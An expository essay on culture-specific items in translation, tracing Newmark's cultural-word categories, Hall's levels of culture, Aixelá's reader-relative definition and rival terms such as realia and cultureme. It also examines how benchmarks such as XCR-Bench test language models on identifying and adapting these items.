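# Culture-Specific Items: From Newmark's Cultural Words to Tests of Language Models

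## What culture-specific items are and how language models are tested on them

In the sentence "We're decorating the house for Halloween this weekend", the word "Halloween" is a culture-specific item, a word or phrase whose reference or connotations are missing or different in the culture of the intended readers. An American reader will think of pumpkins, costumes and children asking for sweets, but a reader in Dhaka may know the word and still not see why anyone would decorate a house for it. Translators have long had to decide what to do with such words. The translation scholar Peter Newmark sorted them into five categories in 1988, and Javier Franco Aixelá gave them their present name in 1996. Researchers now also use them to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work across cultures.

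The Halloween sentence comes from one of those tests, *XCR-Bench*. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected English sentences containing items from American and British life and asked native annotators to rewrite them for readers elsewhere. Halloween became the Lantern Festival in the Chinese version, Durga Puja in the version for the Indian state of West Bengal, Eid-ul-Fitr in the one for Bangladesh, and "Eid or Ramadan celebration" in the Arabic one.

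A text's source culture is the culture it comes from, and its target culture is the culture of its new readers. Speakers of one language can belong to different target cultures. People in both West Bengal and Bangladesh speak Bengali, but the annotators chose a Hindu festival for West Bengal and a Muslim festival for Bangladesh.

All of these replacements are cultural equivalents, meaning items from the target culture that play a similar role to the original. In each version a household still decorates for a festival, but the festivals differ. The Lantern Festival closes the Chinese New Year season in late winter, and people don't dress up as ghosts for Eid. The Chinese version also adds lanterns and festive lights that aren't in the original, so the rewriting changes more than the item itself.

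A translator who wanted only to put the sentence into Chinese would not have made these changes. Chinese has a name for Halloween, and using it would correctly identify the festival these people are preparing for. Adaptation means rewriting a text so that its items suit the target culture, even where that changes what the text describes. Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024), in *Translating Across Cultures*, follow Newmark in treating adaptation as the freest form of translation, and give plays, poetry and film subtitles as typical uses. They note that factual accuracy matters most in legal or medical texts, and that language models may not guarantee it.

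Adaptation can keep the original language or change it. "We're decorating the house for Eid-ul-Fitr this weekend" is an intralingual adaptation because the text stays in English and only the festival changes. The same sentence in Bengali is an interlingual adaptation, which changes the language as well. Singh and his co-authors work only within English, rewriting dialogue from the American sitcom *Friends* for an Indian audience, so that they can study the cultural changes without the added difficulty of translation. They suggest thinking of interlingual adaptation as intralingual adaptation plus machine translation. Kabir and colleagues collected both kinds of adaptation for every sentence.

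A cultural equivalent is also only one procedure, or way of handling an item. A translator could keep "Halloween", add a few words of explanation, or leave it out and write "We're decorating the house this weekend". The best choice depends on the text and on what its readers need from it, which makes the translation of these items hard to test.

### Benchmarks, reference answers and judges

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a researcher can ask it to mark, translate or rewrite a sentence. Its training text contains many statements about festivals, food and manners, but far more about some cultures than others.

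Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Often each task comes with a reference answer that a person has written or approved, and a program compares the model's output with it. In XCR-Bench, two native annotators for each target culture wrote adaptations separately and then discussed their disagreements, and an expert made the final choice.

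A reference answer is a weaker standard for adaptation than an answer key is for a mathematics test, as Kabir and colleagues note. They discuss a sentence about a family planning a "long drive" to relax. A Bengali adapter might change this to "rickshaw rides and street food", or might keep the long drive, since city families now take them too. Kabir and colleagues regard both as valid, so a model can give a good answer that differs from the reference answer.

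Another solution to the same problem is a large language model (LLM) judge, a second model that scores the first model's output against written criteria. Singh and colleagues used a model named Mixtral to rate every change to the *Friends* dialogue for correctness, offensiveness and how well it localised the text, and to grade whole dialogues from 1 to 5. A judge can accept a good answer that no annotator thought of. But its scores depend on how it represents India, and if that representation is thin or stereotyped, the scores will reflect that. XCR-Bench has no LLM judge; all its scores come from automatic comparison with reference answers.

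### Three tasks on one sentence

Kabir and colleagues set each model three tasks: identification, prediction and adaptation. For the Halloween sentence they look like this:

| Task | What the model receives | Reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | We're decorating the house for Halloween this weekend. | "Halloween", marked as the item |
| Prediction | We're decorating the house for [gap] this weekend. | Halloween |
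| Adaptation (Chinese) | The sentence with "Halloween" already marked | We're decorating the house for the Lantern Festival this weekend with lanterns and festive lights; also a version in Chinese |

In identification, the model marks the words in a sentence that it judges to be culture-specific items. The instructions include a definition, one worked example ("tailgating", the American custom of eating and drinking in the car park before a football game), and a note that most items will be American or British. They don't specify who the new readers are. The strict score gives credit only for exactly the right words. The lenient score takes the number of single-character edits between the model's answer and the reference, divides it by the length of the longer of the two, and subtracts the result from 1. If a model marks "for Halloween" instead of "Halloween", four of its 13 characters are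 extra, so its strict score is zero and its lenient score is 1 − 4/13, or about 0.69.

In the prediction task, the researchers remove the item, and the model fills the gap with something an American or British speaker would plausibly say. Language models do something similar in training. The task involves some guessing, at least for this sentence, because people also decorate their houses for Christmas. "Christmas" would score zero on the strict measure. A lenient measure gives partial credit for closeness in meaning, which a program estimates by turning each phrase into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

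Adaptation is the only one of the three tasks that involves a second culture. The model is given a text with the item already marked. It must produce an English version and a version in the target language, and name the procedure it used from a list of twelve that goes back to Newmark. It may answer "Non-transferable" if the target culture has no equivalent. The annotators had a similar option for items that would clash with local norms, and their guidelines give "They met through a dating app" as an example for Arabic.

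The score for an adaptation again measures closeness in meaning to the reference answer, once for the item alone and once for the whole sentence. A model that chose the Mid-Autumn Festival for the Chinese version would earn only partial credit, though the answer seems reasonable because the festival also involves lanterns and falls nearer to Halloween. For the Bengali version, the researchers call the culture simply "Bengali" in their instruction to the model, but they compare the output with both the West Bengal and the Bangladesh references. "Durga Puja" matches only the West Bengal reference, and no single festival would match both.

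### Hall's three levels

Kabir and colleagues label every item with one of three levels of culture, which they credit to the American anthropologist Edward Hall. The levels are meant to cover norms and values as well as festivals and food, which are easier to notice.

Hall (1959), in *The Silent Language*, named the levels formal, informal and technical, and illustrated them with skiing. In Grand Lake, Colorado, everyone went about on skis in winter, including the school principal and the school band, and nobody questioned it. Hall called this kind of behaviour formal. People learn it when an elder corrects their mistakes, and breaking it provokes strong feelings. Weekend skiers from Denver skied for pleasure and could tell a beginner little more than "Watch me". Their skiing was informal behaviour, which people pick up by imitation and whose rules they mostly cannot state. Technical skiing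 came from the Alps, where analysts filmed expert skiers and broke their movements into components that an instructor could explain. Technical behaviour is fully conscious, and a teacher can put it in writing.

XCR-Bench calls the technical level "visible", the formal level "semi-visible" and the informal level "invisible". A "fish and chips supper" by the seaside is a visible item. Saying "grace" before dinner is semi-visible, as is Halloween, which is classed as a ritual. The invisible level includes a building that has no floor 13 because of superstition. The label depends on the sentence as well as the word. In "Let's grab a coffee and catch up sometime!", "coffee" stands for a social tradition more than for a drink. The two annotators who assigned the labels reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the levels are usable but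 far from clear-cut.

Kabir and colleagues cite Hall's *Beyond Culture* (1976) for all this, but that looks like the wrong book. The formal, informal and technical levels are in *The Silent Language* (1959). *Beyond Culture* (reprinted 1989) has chapters on hidden culture and covert culture, but none named for the three levels. A passage from it quoted on the website Human Journey describes two layers, an explicit "surface culture" and "a whole other world" underneath.

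The picture of culture as an iceberg also has a muddled history. In the 1959 passage that introduces his three levels of culture (technical, formal and informal), Hall mentions the iceberg only as a teaching aid for an older theory, which divided culture into overt and covert parts and which he thought inadequate. According to *The Routledge Handbook of Translation and Culture*, however, Hall adapted the iceberg from Freud and arranged his three levels on it by visibility. Translation studies had combined the two by 1996, when Katan's *The Role of Translation in the Transmission of Culture* linked "Hall's Iceberg Model" to the three levels. Katan's later chapter, *Translation as Intercultural Communication* (2009), contains a diagram that places the technical level above the waterline and lists topics at each level.

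The XCR-Bench labels very probably come from Katan's lists, directly or indirectly. All six headings under "visible" in XCR-Bench (architecture, art, dress, food and drink, institutions, and music) appear in his technical level. Nine of the ten headings under "invisible", including time, power and individualism, appear in his informal list.

Hall classified activities by how people learned them and how aware of them they were, rather than by topic. The same activity could be formal, informal or technical, and all three were present in any situation, with one dominant. He found all three in time, his original example. XCR-Bench files time under "invisible", with a sentence about a man who arrives ten minutes early because "punctuality" matters in American culture. Hall also used punctuality as an example, but he put the rule in the formal system. The informal part was the few minutes' leeway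 that people allow each other without thinking about it. The test sentence also states the norm outright, which makes it much easier for a model to mark "punctuality" than if the norm were unstated. So "invisible" in this benchmark is best read as "concerned with values, attitudes and habits of thought", not as "hard to see".

### From handling items to competence

Kabir and colleagues base their tests on the claim that cross-cultural competence in language models requires the ability to identify culture-specific items and adapt them appropriately. They offer this claim as a correction to earlier work. Many benchmarks test cultural knowledge, meaning facts that a quiz could cover, such as which hand Americans wear a wedding ring on. Cultural competence is the ability to act appropriately within or between cultures, which includes knowing when a fact matters and what to do about it. Kabir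 and colleagues argue that their three tasks require this kind of reasoning and go beyond surface-level pattern matching.

The claim is plausible as a minimum requirement. Someone who prepares a text for readers in Dhaka and never notices that "Halloween" might need attention is not doing the job well. But using a benchmark score to measure competence requires the reverse inference, from success with items to competence. A model could have seen Halloween and the Lantern Festival together in its training text and learned the pairing as one more fact, so its success might not show anything beyond knowledge. It could also do well on festivals and food but misjudge when a refusal is polite, so a list of items might not be enough to represent a culture.

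## Newmark's cultural words and their five categories

XCR-Bench and the *Friends* study both use categories that Peter Newmark drew up for students of translation. Newmark (1916–2011) was a professor of translation at the University of Surrey and helped to found translation studies in the English-speaking world. In *A Textbook of Translation* (1988), he gives students practical advice. He wrote the chapter on culture to help them notice words that are likely to cause trouble and decide what to do about each one, not to measure how well anyone knows a culture.

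### Cultural, universal and personal words

Newmark defines culture as "the way of life and its manifestations that are peculiar to a ..." that expresses itself in a particular language. Kabir and colleagues restate this definition without the language, describing culture as the shared way of life of a social group. The change suits their data, because XCR-Bench treats the Bengali speakers of West Bengal and Bangladesh as two communities, while Newmark's wording would seem to make them one. Newmark probably wouldn't have objected, since he allows for several cultures within one language. He gives the German examples of *Jause*, an Austrian afternoon snack, and the *Jugendweihe*, East Germany's alternative to confirmation for atheists. He notes that such words may need translating even for other German speakers.

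He then separates cultural words from universal and personal ones. "Die", "swim" and "star" are universal, and so are "mirror" and "table", because people almost everywhere have these objects. Universal words are rarely hard to translate. "Monsoon", "steppe", "dacha" (a Russian country house) and "tagliatelle" are cultural words, which are a problem to translate unless the source and target cultures overlap. Personal language is one individual's way of talking, such as the coinage "monologger". It is usually hard to translate too, but knowing the culture won't help much.

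Newmark's main test for a cultural word is whether it belongs to a particular language and has no literal translation. He thinks most cultural words are easy to detect this way. He also warns about words like "breakfast", which name a universal function but leave the cultural details open. The translator of an English novel has no problem when a character skips breakfast, but if she cooks it, a reader in China may picture rice porridge when the author meant bacon.

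Newmark doesn't count a regional word for something universal as cultural, so he excludes "loch", which means a lake. More surprisingly, he also excludes "privacy" and the German *Gemütlichkeit* (roughly, cosiness), though he admits that they carry a layer of cultural meaning. Many people would name *Gemütlichkeit* first if asked for a German cultural word.

He calls these distinctions "broad and fuzzy", and his own examples show this. He puts "moors" next to "loch" as a dialect word for something universal, but later in the chapter he treats "moor" as a cultural word for a kind of hill. He also lists "plateau" as a cultural word, then soon afterwards says that people don't perceive it as one, because Russian, German and English adopted it long ago. The "plateau" example shows that a word can stop being cultural once enough languages have borrowed it, so any list of cultural words will go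 out of date.

The literal-translation test also misses customs that people describe in ordinary words. A British publican says "Time, gentlemen, please" to announce that the pub is closing. Each word can be translated literally, but the result would baffle a reader who didn't know the custom, so Newmark recommends explaining what such a phrase does. XCR-Bench includes similar items. In one of its sentences, a man thanks a stranger who held the elevator door open, and the item is "thanked". The word is easy to translate, but it doesn't show that cultures may differ in whether anyone would thank a stranger for that.

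### Cultural focus

A community tends to accumulate words for things it pays a lot of attention to. Newmark calls this "cultural focus", borrowing an existing term. His examples are stereotyped: English words for cricket, French words for wines and cheeses, German words for sausages, Spanish words for bullfighting, Arabic words for camels, and Eskimo words for snow, whose number popular writers have greatly exaggerated.

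Cultural focus makes translation harder because the words come in sets and depend on each other. A "maiden over" in cricket is six consecutive balls from which the batters score nothing. For readers in a country without cricket, a translator has to explain what an over is, and then why a scoreless one is an achievement for the bowler. Newmark describes the problem as a cultural gap, or distance, between the two languages. A gap can exist even where both communities know the thing, because one may distinguish more kinds of it. French has *ville*, *bourg* and *bourgade* for settlements of different sizes, and Newmark says English has no corresponding words.

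Newmark says that a language absorbs more culture as it becomes more specific about plants and animals. Like the discussion above, this suggests that specific words are the hard ones to translate. But he is uneasy about this, because the most general words for morals and feelings, such as "love", "right" and "wrong", are usually harder, as Alexander Tytler had observed in the eighteenth century. Newmark doesn't resolve the tension between his point about specific words and his point about general ones.

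Tests that use culture-specific items have this problem too. The word "wrong" is unlikely to be on any list of such items, so a model could get every word for a cheese or sausage right and still misrepresent what a character thinks is wrong.

### The five categories

Newmark says he adapted his categories from those of Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation. Fernández Guerra (2012), in *Translating culture*, also describes them as following Nida's.

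| Category | What it covers | Some of Newmark's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ecology | Plants, animals, winds, plains, hills | sirocco, tundra, paddy field |
| Material culture | Food, clothes, houses and towns, transport | sake, anorak, rickshaw |
| Social culture | Work and leisure | amah (a nursemaid or maid in Asia), raga, reggae |
| Organisations, customs and ideas | Political, administrative, religious and artistic life | dharma, karma, temple |
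| Gestures and habits | Body language and routine behaviour | cocking a snook (thumbing one's nose), spitting |

Newmark thinks that geographical words are usually free of political and commercial value. How familiar they are depends on how important and how near their country is. Trade can make the name of a plant ordinary, as it did with "mango" and "avocado". Food, however, is for many people the most sensitive expression of a national culture, and translators use a wider range of procedures for food words than for any others.

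In social culture, Newmark separates problems of reference from problems of connotation. English-speaking countries have few shops like the French *charcuterie*, but "pork butcher" will do in most texts, since the reader only needs to know what kind of shop it is. "The working class" is harder to translate, even though French has an obvious counterpart in *la classe ouvrière*, because the phrase has political associations that vary between countries and change over time.

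Gestures can mislead readers even when the translation is accurate. In some cultures people nod to disagree or spit as a blessing, so a reader may wrongly take "he nodded" to mean that the man agreed. Newmark advises translators to distinguish what a gesture looks like from what it means, and to make the meaning clear where the text would otherwise be ambiguous. He also notes that writers often describe gestures in non-cultural language, so his literal-translation test will miss many items in this category.

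The categories overlap. Singh and colleagues put Halloween under social culture, with Thanksgiving and bridesmaids. Kabir and colleagues put holidays under organisations, customs and ideas, and give Hogmanay, the Scottish New Year, as their example. Newmark's wording supports both choices, because a holiday is both a leisure activity and a custom. Fernández Guerra, who illustrates Newmark's categories with Spanish sentences, puts the burning of the Fallas, Valencia's festival monuments, under social culture. Her example for gestures and habits includes *misa* (Mass), though Newmark places religion in another category.

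The same word can also belong to different categories depending on context. Kabir and colleagues class "jeans" as material culture when a man wears them with a white T-shirt, and as social culture when someone wears them to the office on a Friday because the company allows casual dress.

This matters little to a translator, because Newmark doesn't tie particular procedures to particular categories. A student who puts Halloween in the "wrong" one will not translate it any worse. It matters more for a benchmark that reports a separate score for each category, because a low score for "social culture" may depend on whether the holidays are in it. The two annotators who categorised the items in XCR-Bench reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, slightly higher than for Hall's levels. That is decent agreement within one project, but the holidays show that the categories still aren't comparable between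 projects.

### Why Newmark leaves language out

Newmark does not regard language as "a component or feature of culture". "If it were so," he writes, "translation would be impossible." Presumably he means that if a language were part of a culture, all its words would be cultural words, and nothing would translate cleanly into another language.

This is a weak argument, because a language could be part of a culture and still have enough in common with other languages for most of a text to be translated. Fernández Guerra cites the Leipzig school of translation scholars, who hold that the same things can be expressed in all languages, but in different ways. Someone could believe this and still consider language part of culture.

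But Newmark says that he excludes language "operationally", and as a working rule for a textbook chapter this is sensible. It limits the chapter to words for things, customs and institutions that a foreign reader may not know. Other difficulties get their own chapters, and idioms come up in the next one, which is about metaphor. (The line is blurred here as well, since "cock a snook" is an idiom as well as a gesture.)

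Newmark accepts that languages contain "cultural deposits", such as the grammatical gender of nouns for lifeless things, the polite forms of address *Sie* in German and *usted* in Spanish, and the phrase "the sun sets". His definition of cultural words excludes forms of address, even though a Spanish speaker's choice between the familiar *tú* and the formal *usted* reflects a good deal about how two people stand to each other in their society. English has only "you", and Fernández Guerra explains that a translator may have to show the level of formality elsewhere in the text by choosing more formal or more casual English.

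Another of Fernández Guerra's examples contains no cultural words, so a translator looking only for those would find nothing to change. A customer in a Spanish bar can say *¡ponme una cerveza!*, literally "put me a beer!". The imperative is normal there but would be inappropriate in English, so she suggests "Could I please have a beer?"

Other classifications do include language. Nida's 1945 list ended with linguistic culture. Fernández Guerra describes a more recent scheme, which Ku adopted from Molina, with a category for fixed expressions, idioms and insults. Researchers who test language models have also tended to include language. Singh and colleagues explicitly add a category for slang and figures of speech to Newmark's five. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, credit their categories to Newmark but include linguistic symbols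 among them, which is closer to Nida's list than to Newmark's. They also illustrate the cultural adaptation of items with a Chinese saying, "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives", for which they prefer the translation "speak of the devil". Newmark would have treated this saying in his chapter on metaphor.

### What a translator has to weigh

Once a translator has found a cultural word, Newmark lists six contextual factors to consider before choosing a procedure:

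1. the purpose of the text
2. the readers' motivation, and their cultural, technical and linguistic level
3. the importance of the thing in the original text
4. the setting, including whether a recognised translation already exists
5. how recent the word or the thing is
6. what future the thing is likely to have

Newmark gives the most weight to the readers and the setting. He says that expert, educated and uninformed readers will usually need three different translations. For example, administrative documents use "German Federal Parliament", a recognised translation of *Bundestag*. Educated readers can cope with "Bundestag", and for a general readership he suggests "West German Parliament".

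Newmark's own example "tagliatelle" shows how the importance of the thing can affect the translation. If a detective eats some in a thriller, "pasta" may be good enough, but a cookbook has to be more exact. Newmark says little about recency and future. Presumably a new word has no established translation yet, and it is only worth creating one if the thing is going to last. Such guesses can go wrong quickly. Germany reunified two years after the book came out, which made "West German Parliament" obsolete.

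Fernández Guerra gives a similar but shorter list, which includes the translator's aim, the likely readers and, more practically, the time available.

A test that uses single sentences omits most of this information. In XCR-Bench's adaptation task, the model isn't told whether a sentence comes from a novel or a travel guide, or how much the readers already know about American life. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that Newmark's procedures depend on context and audience, which a translator trained in his approach would ask about before starting.

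### Who coined "culture-specific item"

Newmark's own term was "cultural words". "Culture-specific items" became current only with Aixelá's chapter of 1996.

Papers on language models often mistakenly credit Newmark, rather than Aixelá, with the term "culture-specific items". Kabir and colleagues write that Newmark introduced these items and used this name for them, and their reference list omits Aixelá. Singh and colleagues also say Newmark used the term, and Yuan and colleagues cite him for it. *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness* (2023), which presents a collection of translated sentences with 6,983 culture-specific items, uses the term but cites Newmark only for the point that translation involves communication between cultures. The translation scholar Fernández Guerra calls Newmark's scheme a classification of "foreign cultural words". She also discusses an older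 rival term, "realia", which she traces to Vlakhov and Florin.

Kabir and colleagues attribute to Newmark the definition that they give the models. This misattribution matters because "cultural word" and "culture-specific item" do not mean the same thing. In his textbook, Newmark defined culture and offered tests for cultural words. Those tests mostly concern the word itself, namely whether it belongs to one language and whether it has a literal translation. Aixelá's definition of culture-specific items also depends on who will read the translation.

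## Why an item is specific only relative to a reader

Bible translators have long argued about how to translate "lamb". In Hebrew, Spanish and English texts, the lamb is a pure animal, fit for sacrifice, so a translator working from Hebrew into Spanish can use the ordinary Spanish word. Readers of an Inuit language may never have seen a lamb, and readers elsewhere may know the animal well but not associate it with innocence. Franco Aixelá (2013), in *Itens Culturais-Específicos em Tradução*, the authorised Portuguese version of his 1996 chapter, concludes that "lamb" is a culture-specific item in a translation for Inuit readers but not in one for Spanish readers.

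He had tried out the idea in *Specific cultural items and their translation* (1995), a year before the original chapter. In 1996 he defined a culture-specific item as one whose function and connotations in a given text make it a problem to translate, either because the item doesn't exist in the new readers' culture or because it has a different "intertextual status" there.

The definition applies to items in a text, not to words in a dictionary. A character's April birthday poses no problem for a Spanish translator. But T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* opens by calling April the cruellest month, which is a shock in English because English poets associate April with flowers and spring. In Germany and Spain that month is May, so a literal translation, though accurate, loses the shock. Franco Aixelá adds that the gap would be wider still if April were known in the target language's literature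 as the month of the worst hurricanes.

April also shows what he seems to mean by intertextual status, the associations a word has picked up from other texts. Germans have an April, so the first cause (absence) doesn't apply, but the month has different associations in German literature. Neither cause covers difficulties that come from the language alone, so a pun that works only in English is a translation problem but not usually a cultural one.

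An item can be culture-specific even when readers understand it. Franco Aixelá also counts items that the average reader, or anyone with power over the translation, would find unacceptable. This covers "dating app", a term that readers in Cairo know but that the XCR-Bench guidelines give as a possible clash with Arab norms.

### No word is specific in itself

Whether "lamb" is a culture-specific item therefore depends on the text, the group of readers and the date. The identification task in XCR-Bench doesn't specify the new readers, so strictly speaking it has no right answer under this definition.

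The date of a translation matters because cultures mix. Franco Aixelá compared three Spanish translations of Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon*. The 1933 version italicized *golf* as something exotic and English, while the two later versions printed it like any other word. He cites Birgit Bödeker's similar finding about "saloon" in German translations of a single work. Early translators replaced the word with something closer to German life, and the two most recent kept it.

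Under Newmark's list of subject areas, a word counts as cultural even where it is easy to translate. In a text for readers in Dhaka, "monsoon" is still a cultural word for Newmark, but for Franco Aixelá it isn't a culture-specific item. A student relying on the list would also mark "monsoon" and overlook "April".

Machado, in *As marcas lingüístico-culturais do texto e sua manipulação tradutória*, tested the relative definition on *Minha Vida de Menina*, a Brazilian girl's diary. The girl often mentions a *chácara*, which is a house with large grounds or even a small farm, and need not be in the country. The American poet Elizabeth Bishop, who translated the diary into English, thought "farm", "garden" and "country house" would all mislead, so she kept the Portuguese word and explained it in her introduction. The Italian translation uses *fattoria* ("farm"). Machado concludes that *chácara*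 is a culture-specific item between Portuguese and English but not between Portuguese and Italian.

This illustrates the definition, but it is weak evidence that English and Italian readers differ. *Fattoria* is close to the "farm" that Bishop rejected, so the Italian translator may have been less fussy. Any definition that rests on a "translation problem" has this weakness, since one translator will agonise over a word that another doesn't notice. Asking readers in the target culture to mark what they don't understand would be a more direct test, but it would miss Eliot's April, because a German reader would understand the line.

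Readers in one country also differ from each other. Dickins (2012), in *The translation of culturally specific items*, treats "intifada" as now a regular English word. "Sharia" is in the Collins dictionary too, but he thinks many non-Muslims in Britain probably don't know it, so for them it is still a foreign word.

### Realia, culturemes and other rival terms

Mendoza García (2018), in *Unidades de traducción culturalmente marcadas*, lists about twenty names that scholars have given to culture-specific items. She sympathises with the translation scholar Andrew Chesterman, who complained that the field keeps multiplying labels. Until someone had a useful claim that depended on the distinctions, he said, "we could just as well agree to call them all bananas." Some of the terms cover different words, though, so a researcher who counts realia will get a different total from one who counts culture-specific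 items.

"Realia" is Latin for "real things". *How Do I Say Realia in English?* (Zornytskyi, Mosiienko and Vyskushenko, 2023) reports that the Soviet theorist Andrei Fedorov brought the term into translation studies in 1941 and used it for the things themselves. Other scholars soon applied it to the words for those things, and this became the usual meaning. The best-known definition, which Triberio translates into English in *Insights into Translation of Russian Realia*, was given by the Bulgarians Sergey Vlakhov and Sider Florin in 1980. They defined realia as words and phrases for objects that are typical of one nation's life and unfamiliar to another. Such words and phrases carry a national or historical flavour and normally have no exact equivalent in other languages.

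This also mentions a second nation, so it sounds relative. In 1989 R. Zorivchak insisted that realia exist only where someone is comparing two languages, and so made most of Franco Aixelá's point several years before he did. But Vlakhov and Florin allowed a loanword to remain realia even after the borrowing language had fully absorbed it, and jeans are among their examples. Zornytskyi and colleagues think the Russian word for jeans, *dzhinsy*, is no longer realia. By Franco Aixelá's definition, an ordinary mention of jeans is not a culture-specific item for Russians who are familiar with them.

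In 2001, Schäffner and Wiesemann defined a "culture-bound term" as a label for something that exists in only one of the two cultures a translator is comparing, though it may also exist in a third. This definition is narrower than Franco Aixelá's because it covers things that one culture lacks but leaves out differences in connotation. Eliot's April is a culture-specific item for German readers, but it can't be a culture-bound term because both cultures have the month.

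In *How is Culture Rendered in Subtitles?*, Pedersen (2005) chose the term "extralinguistic culture-bound reference", which later became "extralinguistic cultural reference", for his study of 100 English-language films and television programmes and their Scandinavian subtitles. It means an expression that refers to something outside language and that the relevant audience can presumably identify from general knowledge. He leaves out idioms, proverbs, slang and dialect, any of which could be a culture-specific item, but he includes "7-Eleven", which Scandinavian viewers know as well as Americans do, so it gives a subtitler no trouble.

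Pedersen treats familiarity separately and gives it three levels. A transcultural reference, such as 7-Eleven, is familiar to both the original and the new audience. A monocultural one is familiar to the original audience and much less so to the new one. A microcultural one, such as "19, Cranberry Street, Brooklyn" in the film *Moonstruck*, is too local for even most of the original audience to know, so viewers everywhere have to work it out from the context. The level depends on the audience. When people in *Midsomer Murders* look at pictures of the VE Day celebrations, the Swedish subtitle explains that these marked the capitulation in the Second World War, while the Danish one just gives the date, 8 May 1945. Pedersen says this is because Denmark took part in the war and Sweden didn't.

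*Contribución a una delimitación del concepto de cultura* (Gentile and Spoto Zabala, 2018) traces the term "cultureme" to the German scholars Vermeer and Nord, who drew on work by Els Oksaar. Nord defines a cultureme as a social phenomenon that matters to the members of one culture and seems specific to that culture when compared with a corresponding phenomenon in another. A cultureme can therefore be a behaviour, whether or not there is a word for it. Dickins mentions that in many Arab countries people say *na'iman*, roughly "with comfort", to someone who has just had a haircut, and that there is a set reply. This exchange would be a cultureme even if no translator ever encountered it, and it can matter in a text that never mentions it. If a man in an English story comes home from the barber's and his family says nothing of the sort, the words are easy to translate into Arabic, but an Arab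 reader may find the family cold.

*Traduire les culturèmes* (Lungu-Badea, 2009) makes independence from translation one of the defining traits of the cultureme, which is the clearest contrast with Franco Aixelá. Other authors don't treat the cultureme as independent of translation. Lucía Molina's 2001 definition ties it to the problem it causes in translation, and Mendoza García finds this definition very similar to Franco Aixelá's. The term can also cover far more than a phrase. *The translation of legal texts as culturemes* applies it to whole legal texts.

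The term "culture-specific item" has an unrelated meaning in psychometrics, the study of mental testing. There, an item is a test question, and a culture-specific one favors people from one culture over others, such as an intelligence-test question that only someone familiar with cricket could answer. The two senses are easy to confuse in work on language models because each benchmark question is an item in the psychometric sense and may also contain a culture-specific item in the translator's sense.

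### Hard cases

"Sausage" is an everyday word in both the United States and Britain, so British readers of an American text need little help with it. In much of India a sausage is foreign food, and many readers avoid pork, or all meat, for religious reasons. But Goa has its own well-known pork sausage, so the word isn't equally foreign to all Indian readers. How much readers need to know also depends on the text. They can picture the sausage vaguely if a character just drops it on the floor, but if his mother-in-law serves it to him as a test, they need to know what it is and what eating it would mean.

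Whether jeans are a culture-specific item depends on the sentence. Nearly every reader can picture the trousers, but the mention of casual Friday in XCR-Bench may still puzzle readers whose employers don't have one.

The same is true of "coffee". "He spilled coffee on his shirt" is clear to anyone who has heard of coffee. The invitation to "grab a coffee" in XCR-Bench is harder. Where friends meet over tea, a translator can easily substitute tea. Where friends turn up at each other's homes, changing the drink won't help, because the unfamiliar part is arranging to meet in a café. Kabir and colleagues mark only the word "coffee" as the item, which is practical for scoring, but the difficulty comes from the whole sentence.

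A word can name the same thing in both cultures and still mislead. Mikhail Bulgakov's novel *The Master and Margarita* opens with an editor carrying his respectable hat through Moscow on a hot evening. English translators have called it a "pork-pie hat" and a "fedora". Zornytskyi and colleagues object that a Soviet citizen would have thought a pork-pie hat distinctively Anglo-Saxon and a fedora newfangled, and they suggest a homburg. They also point out that in Moscow around 1929 any hat, unlike the proletarian cap, belonged to the old world, so an official editor with a hat looks like a man posing as a member of the old intelligentsia. English readers know what a hat is but will probably miss this association, even if the translator chooses the right kind of hat.

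Sometimes it isn't clear which culture an item comes from. Dickins asks whether curry is an Indian dish, because it originated there, or now also a British one, because millions of people in Britain eat it. The relative definition works fairly well here because it depends only on what the new readers lack. If characters in an English novel eat curry after the pub, readers in Delhi don't need the food explained, but they may need to be told why the characters eat it then.

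### The argument over lists of subject areas

Most writers still sort items by topic, as Newmark did with his five categories. Gentile and Spoto Zabala point out that the usual definitions are extensional, meaning they list what a term covers (plants, institutions, folklore and so on), because nobody has stated clearly enough what the listed things have in common. Franco Aixelá had already complained that authors relied on a kind of collective intuition. He thought the result was arbitrary and, worse, static, treating some items as culture-specific for every pair of cultures and in every text.

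Mendoza García's objection is more practical. She thinks that knowing an item is an animal, a food or a historical event obviously doesn't help a translator choose a procedure. She quotes Roberto Mayoral, who calls such classifications more a hindrance than a help unless each category points to a definite way of translating. In her view, the choice depends on the text, the readers and the purpose of the translation, none of which are recorded in a list of topics.

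Her own model, published in the journal *Hermes*, sorts items by two questions instead. How closely do the two languages and cultures correspond at this point, and how much do the new readers probably know? She illustrates it from children's books translated between Spanish and English. Seven of her twelve types cover items from the source or target culture:

| Situation of the new readers | Example | What the translation has |
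| --- | --- | --- |
| The item is from their own culture | Steven Spielberg, in a Spanish book translated for American children | The same name |
| No equivalent, but they probably know it | Cupcake, for Spanish children today | *Pasteles* (small cakes), in 2009 |
| No equivalent, and they probably don't know it | Kickball | Nothing; the game disappears |
| They have a word, but the idea behind it differs | Spelling, as in an American spelling bee | *Ortografía*, though Spain has no such contests |
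| They have the word and the idea, but don't know the original expression | A 1-800 telephone number | "The police station" |
| They have the word and the idea, and know the original | Dollar | *Dólar* |
| They have the word and the idea, but judge the thing differently | *Colleja*, a slap on the back of the neck that a Spanish mother gives her son | "She chews me out" |

The other five types are for things from a third culture, such as fettuccine in an American book translated for Spain.

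The slap is a good argument for the model. A list of topics would presumably put it under gestures and habits, which would not help the translator. The translator needs to know that American readers would see child abuse where Spanish readers see an irritated mother, which is the reason Mendoza García gives for the softer wording. She also argues that an item can be much longer than a phrase. The whole plot of *Judy Moody Gets Famous!* depends on spelling contests, so the Spanish translator had to decide what to do about the story as well as the word.

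The model has its own weaknesses. Mendoza García estimates what children know without reporting a survey of them. Her types don't cover every combination of answers to her two questions. For example, when something from a third culture has a word but no matching idea in the target culture, she has a type for it if the readers know it but none if they don't. She accepts that the model may need extending. She also drops Franco Aixelá's requirement of a translation problem and asks only that a unit carry some "cultural load", so "dollar" counts. Without a test for cultural load, her criterion comes close to relying on the collective intuition he complained about. Her types narrow the choice of translation procedure more than topics do, but she says they don't settle it.

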